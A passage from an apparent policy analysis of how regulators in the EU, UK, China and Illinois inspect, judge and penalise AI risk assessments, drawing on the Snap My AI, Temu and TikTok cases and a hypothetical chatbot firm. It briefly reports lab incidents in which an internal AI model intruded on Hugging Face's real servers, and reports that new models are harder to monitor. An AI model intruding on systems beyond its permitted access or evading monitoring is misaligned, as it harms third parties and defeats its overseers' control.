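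OpenAI and Anthropic had each volunteered some documents, but the AI Office found these inadequate and followed up with formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November, the Commission asked the two companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

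By 6 December, the Commission was "currently assessing" the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92. All of its known work so far has therefore been done through written documents, and it has relied on the companies' own accounts of what happened.

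The Act may not cover the intrusions, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exempts the companies' tests. The internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not on the market. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may come from developing those models, as well as from selling them. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems, though the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials. A company that thinks its tests are exempt has good reason to answer the authority's questions narrowly.

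Staffing also limits what the AI Office can inspect. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the planned numbers inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is also a campaigner, and helped write an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. Still, 40 people with no other work could not repeat much of what OpenAI did to assess Sol.

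### The UK and China

The UK's information commissioner has the power to question people that Articles 91 and 92 lack. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it, the commissioner can issue three kinds of notice:

- An information notice demands information or, since the 2025 Act, particular documents.
- An assessment notice can make an organisation let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and make staff available for interview.
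- An interview notice, also new in the 2025 Act, makes a named person attend and answer questions. The commissioner must suspect a breach of data protection law or an offence. Former employees can get one too, which is useful in an industry where people change jobs so often.

Destroying or falsifying a document to keep it from the commissioner after an information or assessment notice is a crime.

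The 2025 Act also lets the commissioner demand a report by an "approved person". The organisation nominates an expert and pays for the report. The commissioner approves the nominee or, if that person is unsuitable, chooses someone else. British financial regulators have long used a similar arrangement with banks. The approved-person arrangement partly addresses the problem of lenient auditors, because the commissioner can refuse a friendly firm, decides what the report must cover and receives it directly. An authority with few AI specialists can also use outside ones at the organisation's expense. But the expert may still be lenient in the hope of more work from the organisation.

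These powers concern personal data, so the commissioner could use them to inspect a hospital's DPIA for Ostler's chatbot, but not to find out whether a model can help somebody make a nerve agent.

In China, the provider must submit its assessment to the authorities. Under the 2018 security assessment rules, the cyberspace and police authorities first carry out a written review. They look for missing content and clearly unsuitable methods, and can ask the provider to explain anything unclear. If the review gives them reason to, they then carry out an on-site check. The two authorities should normally visit together and must not disrupt the provider's business.

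Newer data security rules, in force since 20 August 2026, follow a similar pattern. As Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules* explains, companies that handle "important data" must assess their risks every year and file the report within 20 working days. The authorities can check whether a report is authentic. They share their inspection plans to avoid duplicate visits, and they may not charge for inspections. They may require a company to use a certified outside assessor if they find significant risk or after a major breach, whereas the draft rules would have obliged them to do so.

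Automatic filing means that a company can't wait for an official request before writing its assessment. It also gives officials many reports, and they may come to check only that each has the right headings. The British approach produces fewer files and leaves officials more time for each, but they have to know which companies to ask, and the companies have to answer.

### When a company doesn't answer

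In a case that did not concern AI, the American message board 4chan refused to give Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the record of its risk assessment. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess the risk that users will meet illegal content, and Ofcom formally requested 4chan's record in April 2025. 4chan also ignored a second request, about its revenue.

In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering its demands, plus £100 a day until it answered, for up to 60 days. The total could therefore reach £26,000 at most. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and it had already sued Ofcom in an American federal court, arguing that the demands violated its right to free speech.

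Ofcom could fine 4chan without judging the quality of a risk assessment, because a missing reply is simple to prove. It still had to keep investigating separately whether 4chan had assessed its risks at all and, if so, how well.

A frontier developer has more to lose than 4chan, since it has paying customers in Europe and probably offices there. The EU Act also requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact. AI developers are therefore less likely to refuse outright than to give a late, partial answer, which is harder to punish.

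### The gap in Illinois

Illinois will require a much more thorough examination of frontier developers than most authorities could carry out themselves, but the state may not get to read the full report. Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the developer sends a redacted copy of the auditor's report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Either may ask for access to the report, but the Act describes this as access "with redactions" and does not expressly entitle them to the full version.

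The developer may redact information where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted.

Suppose the auditor finds that a developer skipped a safeguard it had promised, and explains how an attacker could have used the gap. The developer blacks out the whole passage for cybersecurity reasons. Those reasons may justify redacting the explanation, but not the finding that the developer broke its promise. The attorney general could sue on the ground that the published report isn't a "compliant document", but would have to argue, without having read the passage, that it didn't need redacting.

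There are some ways around this. A developer can hand over the full report voluntarily. The Act protects employees with safety responsibilities who tell the attorney general about violations. In a lawsuit, a court could order the developer to produce the report, and the attorney general may have investigative powers under other laws. But a lawsuit needs some initial evidence, which the auditor may be unable to supply because the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

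The Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to hold such reports sometimes. They may have forgotten to say how the state would get them.

The Act lets a developer require its auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. One more sentence in the Act could let a state official read the audit report on the same terms. This would address a developer's reasonable objection that a state emergency agency is not the safest place to keep a list of weaknesses in the developer's model security. Without this access, the auditor, a private firm that the developer chose and paid, will know more about the developer's compliance than the state does.

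### Trade secrets, legal advice and security

Companies have good reasons to worry about inspections, because an inspector may see how a model works, what the company's lawyers think of it and how somebody could steal it. There is a safeguard for each of these worries, but a company can abuse most of them to hide a bad assessment.

Laws usually let officials see trade secrets but forbid them to pass them on. The EU Act binds authorities and their experts to confidentiality, and China's 2018 rules do the same for officials. Protecting secrets is harder when one company's secrets are evidence against another. If the European Commission investigates OpenAI using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI has a right to know the case against it. The Commission's regulation normally lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read the full documents, while OpenAI's own staff see only a redacted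 version. A company that claims a secret may have to justify the claim document by document, and if it doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Illinois would benefit from a similar rule.

Legal privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer. The UK commissioner can't use a notice to obtain a company's legal advice about its data protection duties. This also helps the public, because a company that can speak frankly to its lawyer is more likely to find out that it is breaking the law. But a company might have its lawyers commission the risk assessment and then claim that the whole document is legal advice. Officials can still ask for the test logs, which don't become legal advice just because a lawyer has read them. In a 2010 competition case involving the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, the EU's highest court refused to extend privilege to a company's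 communications with its in-house lawyers. No court has yet decided whether the same applies under the AI Act.

Security may be the best reason to limit an inspection, because nobody can take back stolen weights. Before the Commission appoints an expert, it must check the expert's security arrangements, and it can end the appointment if they lapse. Inspectors rarely need their own copy of the weights, and they can often avoid holding anything dangerous by working on the developer's computers.

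If the Commission switches off logging, a developer might not notice that somebody had stolen an inspector's password and was using it to copy the model. The regulation allows the Commission to disable logs only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. It might be better to keep the logs running but encrypt them, and give a third party the key so that it could open them if something went wrong. The developer would still get an alarm if an unusual amount of data left its systems, but it couldn't read the inspectors' questions.

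## How an authority finds an assessment insufficient

The officials who inspected Ostler's chatbot know that it gives dangerous answers in Turkish. This fault alone doesn't prove that Ostler's risk assessment was inadequate, because a company can test thoroughly and still miss something. To find the assessment insufficient, the officials have to show that Ostler failed to do something it should have done when it assessed the chatbot.

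The European Commission has treated poor risk assessment and inadequate safeguards as separate breaches in its case against Temu, an online marketplace. In May 2026, it decided that Temu had assessed its risks badly. In November, it took the preliminary view that Temu's safeguards, including its product checks and content moderation, were also inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). The case does not concern AI, and both findings rest on the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

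### Five grounds for a finding

An assessment can be insufficient because parts are missing, its scope is wrong, its method is unsuitable, the evidence doesn't support its conclusions, or the company wrote it too late or failed to update it.

A missing part is the easiest defect to prove, because the official can compare the document with the list in the law. Under Article 35 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must describe how the organisation will use personal data, assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures that will address those risks. If a DPIA contains no measures, the company can hardly argue that the official has misunderstood its technology. However, a company can fix this defect quickly but poorly by writing a paragraph under the missing heading.

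To find an assessment incomplete, an official needs a list of what it must contain. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese regulators dropped a compulsory report template from the draft of their August 2026 data security rules. Companies instead follow national standards or their own regulator's rules. They can fit the report to their business more easily, but officials may find it harder to show that something is missing.

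An assessment has the wrong scope if the company leaves out part of the system, a group of users or a kind of harm that it should have covered. Ostler's English-only tests are an example. A much worse one comes from the social media platform X, where users used the built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. None of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA had mentioned Grok as a risk.

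Anyone can confirm that omission by searching the reports for the word "Grok". The dispute is about whether Grok belonged in them. Vergnolle examined the three available variants of Grok and concluded that it was either part of X's own service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026.

A method is unsuitable if it could not have revealed the risk, however carefully the company applied it. In November 2026, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommender system, which picks videos based on what a user has watched, draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about, for example, sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that TikTok gave one set of ratings to the category "Online Engagement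 Risks", which covers both rabbit holes and dangerous challenges. Readers cannot tell from those ratings how likely the rabbit holes are.

TikTok also drew a conclusion that its evidence didn't support. It rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium", partly because it had removed videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes spaces out similar videos that break no rules. As Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

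That case is unusually clear because TikTok's evidence was about something else. Officials have a much harder time when the evidence is relevant but may not be enough. Suppose Ostler's filter had blocked all 400 dangerous requests in its tests and Ostler had concluded that the filter misses fewer than one in 10,000. The officials can use arithmetic to show that 400 tests are too few to support this conclusion. A filter that misses one request in 200 still has a 13% chance of blocking 400 in a row, and Ostler would need about 30,000 tests without a miss to support its claim with 95% confidence.

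But in fact the filter missed nine requests, and Ostler concluded that the remaining risk was "acceptable", which the officials can't refute with a calculation. They would have to argue that no reasonable company could have accepted the risk, and Ostler could probably find an expert who disagreed. The officials would also have to disregard the pharmacist's complaint, since Ostler didn't know about it when it decided.

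British courts allow companies some latitude in assessing risk. In a 2019 case about the South Wales police's use of face recognition, the High Court held that an organisation writing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The organisation fails to meet this standard if its approach is "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking". The High Court accepted the police's assessment, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2020 because the police had wrongly assumed that their use of the technology did not infringe the right to privacy. An authority that wants to challenge a conclusion will often do best to look for a false assumption behind it.

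An authority can easily prove that an assessment was late if the file has reliable dates, but a failure to update is harder to prove because the company can argue that nothing important changed. The UK's Online Safety Act requires an updated assessment before any "significant" change to a service. Ofcom opened its investigation into X and Grok in January 2026 partly to determine whether X had done this. Lawmakers could prevent many such arguments by listing changes that always count as significant, such as a new model, a new group of users or the removal of a safeguard.

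### Snap's "My AI"

*Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) is probably the best public record of how an authority judges an AI risk assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, issued the decision about My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat that runs on OpenAI's GPT technology.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released the feature, a chatbot called My AI, to paying subscribers on 27 February and to all UK users on 19 April. In the seven weeks before the wider release, about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

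Snap assessed the risks before both releases. It dated its first DPIA 24 February, three days before the launch, and its second 13 April. In March it also asked the ICO for a meeting, which took place the day after the wider release. Snap then declined to share its DPIA, calling it a "live document", until the ICO formally demanded every version on 19 May. The third version is dated the same day, and the fourth is dated 26 May, the day Snap first replied.

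On 6 October 2023, the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. It had provisionally found defects under all four headings of Article 35.

| Required content | What Snap left out of the first four DPIAs | What Snap added in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Adequate explanations of how it used data for advertising and how long it kept each kind; clear information on sensitive data, such as ethnicity and sexual orientation; user numbers | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft (which supplied the advertisements) did with a query; retention periods; kinds of sensitive data; daily and monthly user numbers |
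| Necessity and proportionality | How generative AI differed from Snapchat's ordinary search function | A comparison with older services, including whether people would tell a chatbot more |
| Risks | Advertising to teenagers; large-scale use of sensitive data; teenagers' understanding of the technology; reasons for its ratings | Seven general risks, with reasons for each rating; a separate assessment for ages 13 to 17 against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code |
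| Safeguards | Extra measures for teenagers, in the first two versions; an explanation of the policies it relied on | Measures for teenagers; the effect of each safeguard; alternatives it had rejected, with reasons |

Boardman reports in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* that Snap's early ratings described the risk of biased or misleading answers only as "probable", "significant" and "high". A reader could not tell from these words how much thought Snap had given the risk.

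One safeguard in Snap's first three DPIAs was an on-screen notice that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap later moved this instruction to a support page without explaining why, although the ICO had evidence that people were sharing sensitive information with My AI.

Snap had also recorded, in all four versions, that the risk to teenagers remained "high" after its safeguards and that it accepted that risk. UK law requires a company in that position to consult the ICO before it starts using the data, and Snap hadn't. Snap said the entry was a mistake. A senior executive stated in writing that staff had decided on "medium" at meetings in late February, and that nobody had noticed the error in four successive documents. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's account but accepted it.

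Snap submitted its fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023, 47 days after the preliminary notice, and put its case at a hearing in December. On 21 May 2024, the ICO decided that the fifth version had complied with Article 35 since the day Snap submitted it, so the ICO had no grounds for a final enforcement notice. Its findings against the first four versions stayed provisional, although the final decision still describes their risk analysis as "cursory".

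The preliminary notice proposed that Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA complied. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) explains that this would have meant not offering the chatbot to UK users. The ICO never made the order, and My AI stayed available the whole time.

### Did the notice work?

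Slaughter and May, a law firm, describes the preliminary notice as effectively a "to do" list. Snap worked through it in less than seven weeks, after four versions of the DPIA had repeated the same faults over a period of months. Snap also changed the product, revising the on-screen notice in December 2023 and later letting parents switch off My AI on their teenagers' accounts. The ICO secured these changes without a long and expensive appeal, and Snap avoided a fine and a sudden withdrawal of its product.

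The objection is that all of it came too late. Article 35 requires an assessment before a company starts using the data, so that it can still change its plans. When Snap submitted an adequate DPIA, the fifth version, paying subscribers had been using My AI for 268 days and everyone else for 217. Many of these people were children, and the new version could not undo what users had already told the chatbot.

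Slaughter and May also worries that companies will conclude they need to comply only if the ICO intervenes. Snap's later record gives this worry some support. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes how Snapchat reworked another risk assessment, under the Online Safety Act, after pressure from Ofcom. Snap may not have learned to wait for the regulator, but the second case doesn't suggest that the first notice led it to get assessments right on its own.

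Snap approached the ICO first, and the law firm suggests the mild outcome may have been a reward for that. Rewarding companies for coming forward is a reasonable policy, but Snap is an odd company to reward because it refused to hand over the DPIA. Stephen Almond, the ICO official who signed the decision, called the case a "warning shot" and said the ICO would continue to use all its powers.

The notice clearly improved the document and some of the safeguards, but the ICO deliberately did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were right. For instance, Snap had concluded that people would probably be "more tentative" with My AI than with older services, a conclusion that many people who have confided in a chatbot would dispute. The ICO accepted that Snap had now considered the question, but made no finding on whether its answer was reasonable.

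This makes the fifth DPIA weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests. Boardman, who advises companies on data protection, sums up one lesson of the decision as "Longer is better" and thinks large language models could make such explanations better and cheaper to write. They surely can, but they also let a company produce a full page of reasons for each rating without anyone there having thought about the risk. An authority that asks only for more explanation may therefore get a longer document with no more thought behind it.

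### Tests in other laws

Other authorities have to prove different things before they can demand better work.

| Law | What the authority has to find | What it can then require | Does it concern AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 80 | The provider wrongly classified a system as not high-risk | Compliance with the high-risk rules | Yes |
| China's 2018 security assessment rules | Missing content or a clearly improper method | A new assessment by a set date | Online services in general, including generative AI |
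| UK Online Safety Act | The assessment was not "suitable and sufficient", or the company did not keep it up to date | Steps to comply | Online services in general, including some with AI chatbots |
| EU Digital Services Act | The company did not diligently identify, analyse and assess systemic risks | An action plan | Mostly not, but it now covers ChatGPT |

#### A wrong classification

Article 80 of the EU AI Act covers providers who have classified their own AI systems as not high-risk. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider was wrong, it evaluates the system against the conditions for the exemption and the Commission's guidelines. If the system is high-risk, the authority must require the provider to bring it into compliance, and may set a deadline. If people use the system in other member states, the authority must tell the Commission and those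 states.

The authority has to show that the provider's classification was wrong, however well or poorly the provider justified it. Suppose Ostler claims that its tool for sorting job applications performs a narrow procedural task, and the authority discovers that the tool also labels some applications "less useful". The authority could find the assessment insufficient even if Ostler had written a thoughtful ten-page justification. If the classification had been right, the authority couldn't have done so just because the justification was a single careless sentence.

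This is an easier question than whether a risk is acceptable, because the law sets the conditions. But Ostler would have good reason to fight the finding, because it would then need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a conformity assessment, whereas Snap only had to write a better DPIA.

#### A fresh assessment in China

China's 2018 rules expressly cover two of the five grounds. Officials who find that a report lacks required content, or that its method is clearly improper, must order the provider to redo the assessment by a set date. The rules have no similar provision for a report that is complete and uses a proper method but reaches a doubtful conclusion.

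Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a Chinese law firm's guide to the position in 2023, gives the usual time from submission to approval as no more than a month. Developers of large models faced a second, stricter assessment, with reports that normally ran to over a hundred pages. The firm found that officials applied this second assessment without clear guidance in the law. A developer whose report failed would therefore have had trouble knowing what standard it had missed, or proving that officials had applied the standard wrongly.

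#### "Suitable and sufficient"

The Online Safety Act test is the broadest. Katten, another law firm, explains that online services must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of illegal content. British workplace safety regulations use the same phrase. An assessment can fail this test because of a missing part, a bad method or an overly optimistic conclusion, so completing every section isn't enough. The drawback is that reasonable people can disagree about what is sufficient, and the authority has to show that the assessment falls short.

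Before Ofcom can make a final finding, it must issue a provisional decision setting out its views and evidence, and let the company respond. In the Grok case, it did not reach that stage on whether X had properly assessed the risks to children. After X fixed a problem with how it kept children away from pornography, Ofcom stopped pursuing that question for the time being and concentrated on illegal content. That may have been a sensible use of its staff, but if authorities always drop the question of the assessment once a company fixes the fault, companies will learn little about what a good assessment looks like.

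#### Temu's generic assessment

The Commission's preliminary finding against Temu is useful even though it concerns toys and phone chargers, because the Commission tested the risk itself. It had an independent organisation buy and examine products from Temu. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025), the results showed that shoppers were very likely to find products that broke the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commission called Temu's October 2024 assessment "inaccurate" and criticised it for relying on general industry information.

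The final decision came in May 2026, with a fine of €200 million. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three defects:

- Temu used general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, which was an unsuitable method.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products. A very high percentage of the chargers in the test failed basic safety checks, so this conclusion was wrong as well as unsupported.
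- It did not properly assess how its own recommender systems and its promotions by influencers could spread illegal products, so the scope was too narrow.

Temu objected that the decision concerned its first DSA assessment and did "not reflect the current state of our systems", according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. The objection doesn't answer the finding, since Temu had a duty to assess its risks properly in 2024, but it does show how slow the process was. The Commission opened the case on 31 October 2024 and took almost 19 months to decide it. It accepted Temu's plan to fix the problems on 26 October 2026 and gave the company four months to produce a new interim assessment, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports. The replacement was therefore due about 28 months after the bad assessment, and a frontier developer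 might release several generations of models in that time.

The same duty now applies to ChatGPT, which the European Commission has classified as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). If OpenAI's assessment relied on general research about chatbots instead of the plentiful data it has about its own users, the Commission could object for the same reason it objected to Temu's.

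### What a usable notice contains

The ICO lists what its final enforcement notices set out: what needs correcting and why, the action required, the timescale, how to report on it and the right to appeal. That is a good start. The cases above suggest seven things that any notice of insufficiency needs:

1. The standard. The company needs to know which duty it failed to meet, and the developers who faced China's stricter assessment often could not.
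2. The defect. "Inadequate" is too vague to act on. The notice should identify the ground and the passage.
3. The evidence. Temu could argue with the chargers, one by one if it wanted to, but it couldn't dismiss them as an official's opinion.
4. The work required. This should be something that would expose the risk, such as a new test. A demand for more detail invites padding.
5. The deadline. Snap needed 47 days to rewrite a document. A company that has to run new tests may need longer.
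6. The system's status in the meantime. The notice should state whether people may go on using the system, and with what limits.
7. The right to respond. Authorities make mistakes too, and Snap persuaded the ICO to drop one of its provisional findings entirely.

For Ostler, a notice could fit on one page:

> This notice to Ostler concerns its public chatbot. The law requires you to assess foreseeable harm to everyone to whom you offer the chatbot. You offer it in English, Polish and Turkish, but all 400 test conversations in your file are in English, so the scope of your assessment is too narrow. We asked the version you assessed 50 questions about medicine doses in Turkish, and a pharmacist judged 14 of the answers dangerous. We attach all 50 questions and answers. Hold at least 400 test conversations in Polish and 400 in Turkish. Before you begin, write down what share of dangerous answers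 you would accept, and why. Then reconsider your conclusion and send us the new assessment with the full conversations. We must receive these within 60 days of the date of this notice. You may keep offering the chatbot in English. In Polish and Turkish, it must refer every question about medicine doses to a pharmacist until we accept your new assessment. If you cannot make it do so reliably, switch those languages off. You may dispute any of this within 14 days, in writing or at a meeting, and we will then confirm, change or withdraw the notice within another 14 days. The limits on Polish and Turkish apply from today.

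The notice requires Ostler to choose an acceptable failure rate before it sees the results. If Ostler writes down 1% and then finds 5%, it will have a hard time calling the risk acceptable, and the officials can more easily challenge it if it does. The notice leaves how to improve the filter to Ostler's engineers, who know more about that than the officials do.

The limits on Polish and Turkish are the biggest difference from the Snap case, where nothing changed for users until Snap chose to change it. They could also do the most harm if the officials are wrong, because someone in Istanbul who can't reach a pharmacist at night might have got a correct answer from the chatbot. The limits therefore cover only questions on which the officials have evidence of danger or Ostler has no evidence of safety, and Ostler gets an answer to any objection within 28 days.

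### Do officials know enough to judge methods?

Ostler is an easy case because anyone can see that English tests reveal little about Turkish. The methods that frontier developers use are much harder to judge, and the people who understand them best mostly work for the developers. An official who rejects a sound method could delay a useful product or force a company to run an outdated test. An official who feels unqualified to judge may approve anything that looks thorough.

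Officials can spot many serious defects with very little technical knowledge, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. An official could notice that Snap gave no reasons for its ratings, or that X's reports never mentioned Grok, without knowing how a language model works. Even METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey rested largely on the wording of the questions, which an official with some experience of opinion polls could have judged.

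Authorities can also test what a system does without understanding how it works. The Commission paid an outside organisation to examine products on Temu and didn't need to understand how Temu's software ranked them. Ofcom planned a similar test of Grok. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* reports that Ofcom's own researchers were to test the chatbot in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control. If a company reports that its safeguards work and officials quickly get around them, the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

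This approach fails for the most dangerous abilities. Officials can't safely test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon by letting people try to build one. They would have to judge indirect tests, such as OpenAI's test on virus shells. An intelligent official could ask why OpenAI set the threshold where it did, and could object if OpenAI had no answer. But if OpenAI gave a detailed answer, the official would need a virologist to judge it. Two virologists might disagree, and the official would then have to choose between them without knowing enough virology to tell who was right.

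The sceptic is right about some findings that a conclusion is unsupported and about some disputes over methods, and these are the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. Authorities will need to hire or borrow specialists for them. Until they do, it would be more honest to limit a finding to what the officials could judge. The ICO did this with Snap when it said it was not endorsing the company's conclusions. Readers of the decision know that the ICO checked whether Snap had done the analysis, and that nobody independent has confirmed the results.

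Publishing the reasons would also help, because outside specialists could then point out an authority's mistakes. The ICO's decision on Snap is about 60 pages long. Ofcom has been less open, and *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2026) criticises its lack of transparency about what happens to the risk assessments it receives.

The DSA goes further by making companies publish their risk assessments and the outside audits of them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of these documents that an AI assistant can search, with references to the original pages. An official who suspects that a company has copied generic material could use the library to compare the company's report with those of its competitors in a few minutes. The official would still have to read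 the passages, but would not need special knowledge of AI to see that two paragraphs are the same.

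## Correction, penalties and appeal after a notice

Ostler has received its one-page notice and has 60 days to act on it. It can do the work the notice requires, argue that the officials are wrong, or ignore them.

### If the company corrects its assessment

Suppose Ostler's staff set a limit of 1% on dangerous answers to dosing questions, hold the 800 conversations, repair the filter, repeat the tests and submit the new assessment on day 52.

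The officials should ask the chatbot new questions, not just the original 50, because they attached those to the notice and Ostler could have fixed only those answers. Fifty new questions would almost certainly expose a fault as large as the first one, when 14 of 50 answers were dangerous. But to be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1%, the officials would need about 300 new questions with no dangerous answers. If the chatbot passes, they lift the limits on Polish and Turkish and close the case in writing, naming the version they accepted. If it fails, they keep the limits and send a second notice with a shorter deadline.

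Correction periods vary widely between laws. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority can give a company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system. That is long enough to switch off a feature but often too short to repeat a large set of tests, so the company may have to withdraw its system first and finish the assessment later. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company 60 days to correct a violation before the state's attorney general can sue. The Illinois Act has no correction period, although the attorney general could still write to a developer before suing.

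If the provider of a general-purpose model offers to reduce a systemic risk, the European Commission can make the offer binding and close the case without a fine.

### If the company disputes the finding

Ostler can first ask the officials to reconsider, which is cheap and quick. If they refuse, it needs somebody independent to decide.

Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation can appeal against an enforcement notice to a tribunal, which can re-examine the facts. The organisation normally doesn't have to comply until the tribunal decides, unless the Information Commissioner has declared the matter urgent. In the EU, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes on the provider of a general-purpose model, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. In Illinois, the attorney general has to convince a court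 before a developer has to pay a penalty for a weak document.

Whether the notice applies during the appeal can matter more than who wins. Suppose Ostler earns $200,000 a month from its Polish and Turkish users, the notice requires it to switch those languages off, and the appeal takes a year. If the appeal pauses the notice, Ostler earns $2.4 million even if it loses, so it has a good reason to appeal even with no chance of winning. If the notice stays in force and Ostler turns out to be right, it has lost $2.4 million because of the officials' mistake.

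A reasonable compromise is to keep the limits that protect people from immediate danger and pause everything else. Ostler's chatbot would keep referring Turkish dosing questions to a pharmacist, but the 800 test conversations would be on hold until the tribunal ruled.

### If the company ignores the notice

An authority needs a penalty for ignoring its notices that is higher than the penalty for the original fault. UK law sets the maximum fine for a poor data protection impact assessment at £8.7 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and doubles it for defying an enforcement notice. Under the EU AI Act, if a company doesn't correct a system in time, the national authority must take provisional measures itself, such as restricting the system or taking it off the market.

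The state would have a harder time in Illinois, because the Illinois General Assembly's Act does not provide for a notice of insufficiency. Its daily penalty applies only to the disclosure statement about a developer's owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file the statement, or to correct false information in it, can owe $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, a small sum for a frontier developer.

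### The maximum penalties

| Law | For a poor assessment | For false or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misleading an authority or notified body |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | The same |
| California SB 53 | $1 million, if a required document does not comply | $1 million |
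| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, on the same condition | The same |
| Illinois Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, on the same condition | The same, plus $1,000 a day over the disclosure statement |
| UK data protection law | £8.7 million or 2% of turnover | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, for defying an information notice |

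The American figures come from the comparison by Latham & Watkins. In the European and UK rows, the limit is the higher of the two amounts, except that the EU applies the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. If Ostler had a turnover of €8 million, it could be fined at most €240,000 over its hiring software. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) also lists a top tier of €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that is for prohibited uses of AI, not poor assessments.

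None of the three American laws punishes a developer simply for assessing a risk badly. In Illinois, the attorney general has to show that a required document didn't comply, or that the developer broke its own framework, made a false statement, or skipped the audit or an incident report. A statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A developer that writes an undemanding framework, follows it and describes the results honestly may therefore face no penalty. The duties to have a framework and follow it don't begin until January 2028.

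For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* sets a lower maximum fine for misleading an authority than for the breach a company might want to hide. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion that admits a serious breach when asked risks a fine of up to €300 million. If it lies and the authority finds out, it risks up to €100 million more. Assuming maximum fines, lying is cheaper on average unless the authority uncovers more than 75% of lies. In practice, an authority would probably reduce the fine for a company that cooperated and increase it for one that didn't, which makes lying less attractive.

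For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for a breach and for an incorrect or missing answer. This is better than a lower maximum for answers, because the fine for a false answer can be as high as the fine for the breach it conceals.

### When skimping pays

Skimping on an assessment pays when

S > p × F

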